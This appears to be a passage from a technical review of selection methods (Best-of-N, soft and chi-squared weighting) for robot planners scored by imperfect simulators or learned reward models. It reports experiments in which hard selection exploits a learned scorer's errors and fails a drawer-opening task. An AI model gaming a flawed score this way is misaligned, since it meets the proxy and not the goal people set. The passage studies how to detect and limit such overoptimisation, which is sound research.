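The team also tried soft Best-of-N at N = 75, with β set to 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. Here β multiplies the score, so a larger value means harder selection, the reverse of the earlier convention. The team ran each setting ten times on each of the 60 cases, for 600 episodes per setting. The table compares Best-of-N with one of the better soft settings for each error, in percent.

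| Simulator error | Best-of-N, safe completion | Best-of-N, violations | β | Soft, safe completion | Soft, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5 | 9.8 | 2 | 45.8 | 8.2 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7 | 7.8 | 16 | 53.0 | 5.2 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8 | 9.5 | 8 | 52.2 | 7.2 |

The improvement is modest, and no single β was best on both measures for every error. The largest gain in safe completion, 4.4 points, is about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent, and its β was picked after seeing the results. Two of the soft results also exceed the 49.8% that Best-of-N achieved with an accurate simulator, which correcting for simulator errors cannot fully explain. The excess could be chance, or softer selection may also compensate for a score that covers only the next five steps.

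Changing the weights on safety and task progress gave mixed results. Khattar and colleagues fitted the weights with the method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, maximising the accurate simulator's score on saved decisions. With position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero, presumably because the predicted violations had become too unreliable to help. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. Both measures got worse when the simulator's arm was too weak and improved slightly when it was too strong.

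As with reward-model ensembles, a second score protects less when it shares the first one's errors. Here both scores come from the same simulated movement, so one object misplaced in the simulation can make a movement look both safe and effective.

### When the labeller shares the scorer's mistake

Bakshi and Bose study shared errors in a planner that samples 256 action sequences and combines them with weights based on a learned score. They prove that chi-squared weights are best in the worst case if the strength of selection matches the spread of the scorer's errors across the samples. If that spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no selection can guarantee a gain.

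The spread is hard to estimate. Disagreement among five scorers understated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because all five had learned from the same labels. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer, and the scorer learned from 300 comparisons by one of the researchers. When this person expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The planner's starting policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, but hard selection on the learned score failed in all 20 of its runs. Fixed-strength chi-squared weights failed in all ten runs, and a pessimistic ensemble failed in nine of ten.

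Bakshi and Bose then estimated the scorer's error from 100 pairs of the planner's samples. When they ranked the pairs by true reward, the planner stopped selecting and the drawer opened in all 50 runs. When the researcher who had labelled the training data ranked them, the estimated error was too low, and the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all ten.

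A shared bias may not be the whole explanation. Both people rated about 70% of the pairs as ties, so the estimate relied mostly on easy pairs. After a correction for ties, the first person's rankings also led to success in all ten runs.
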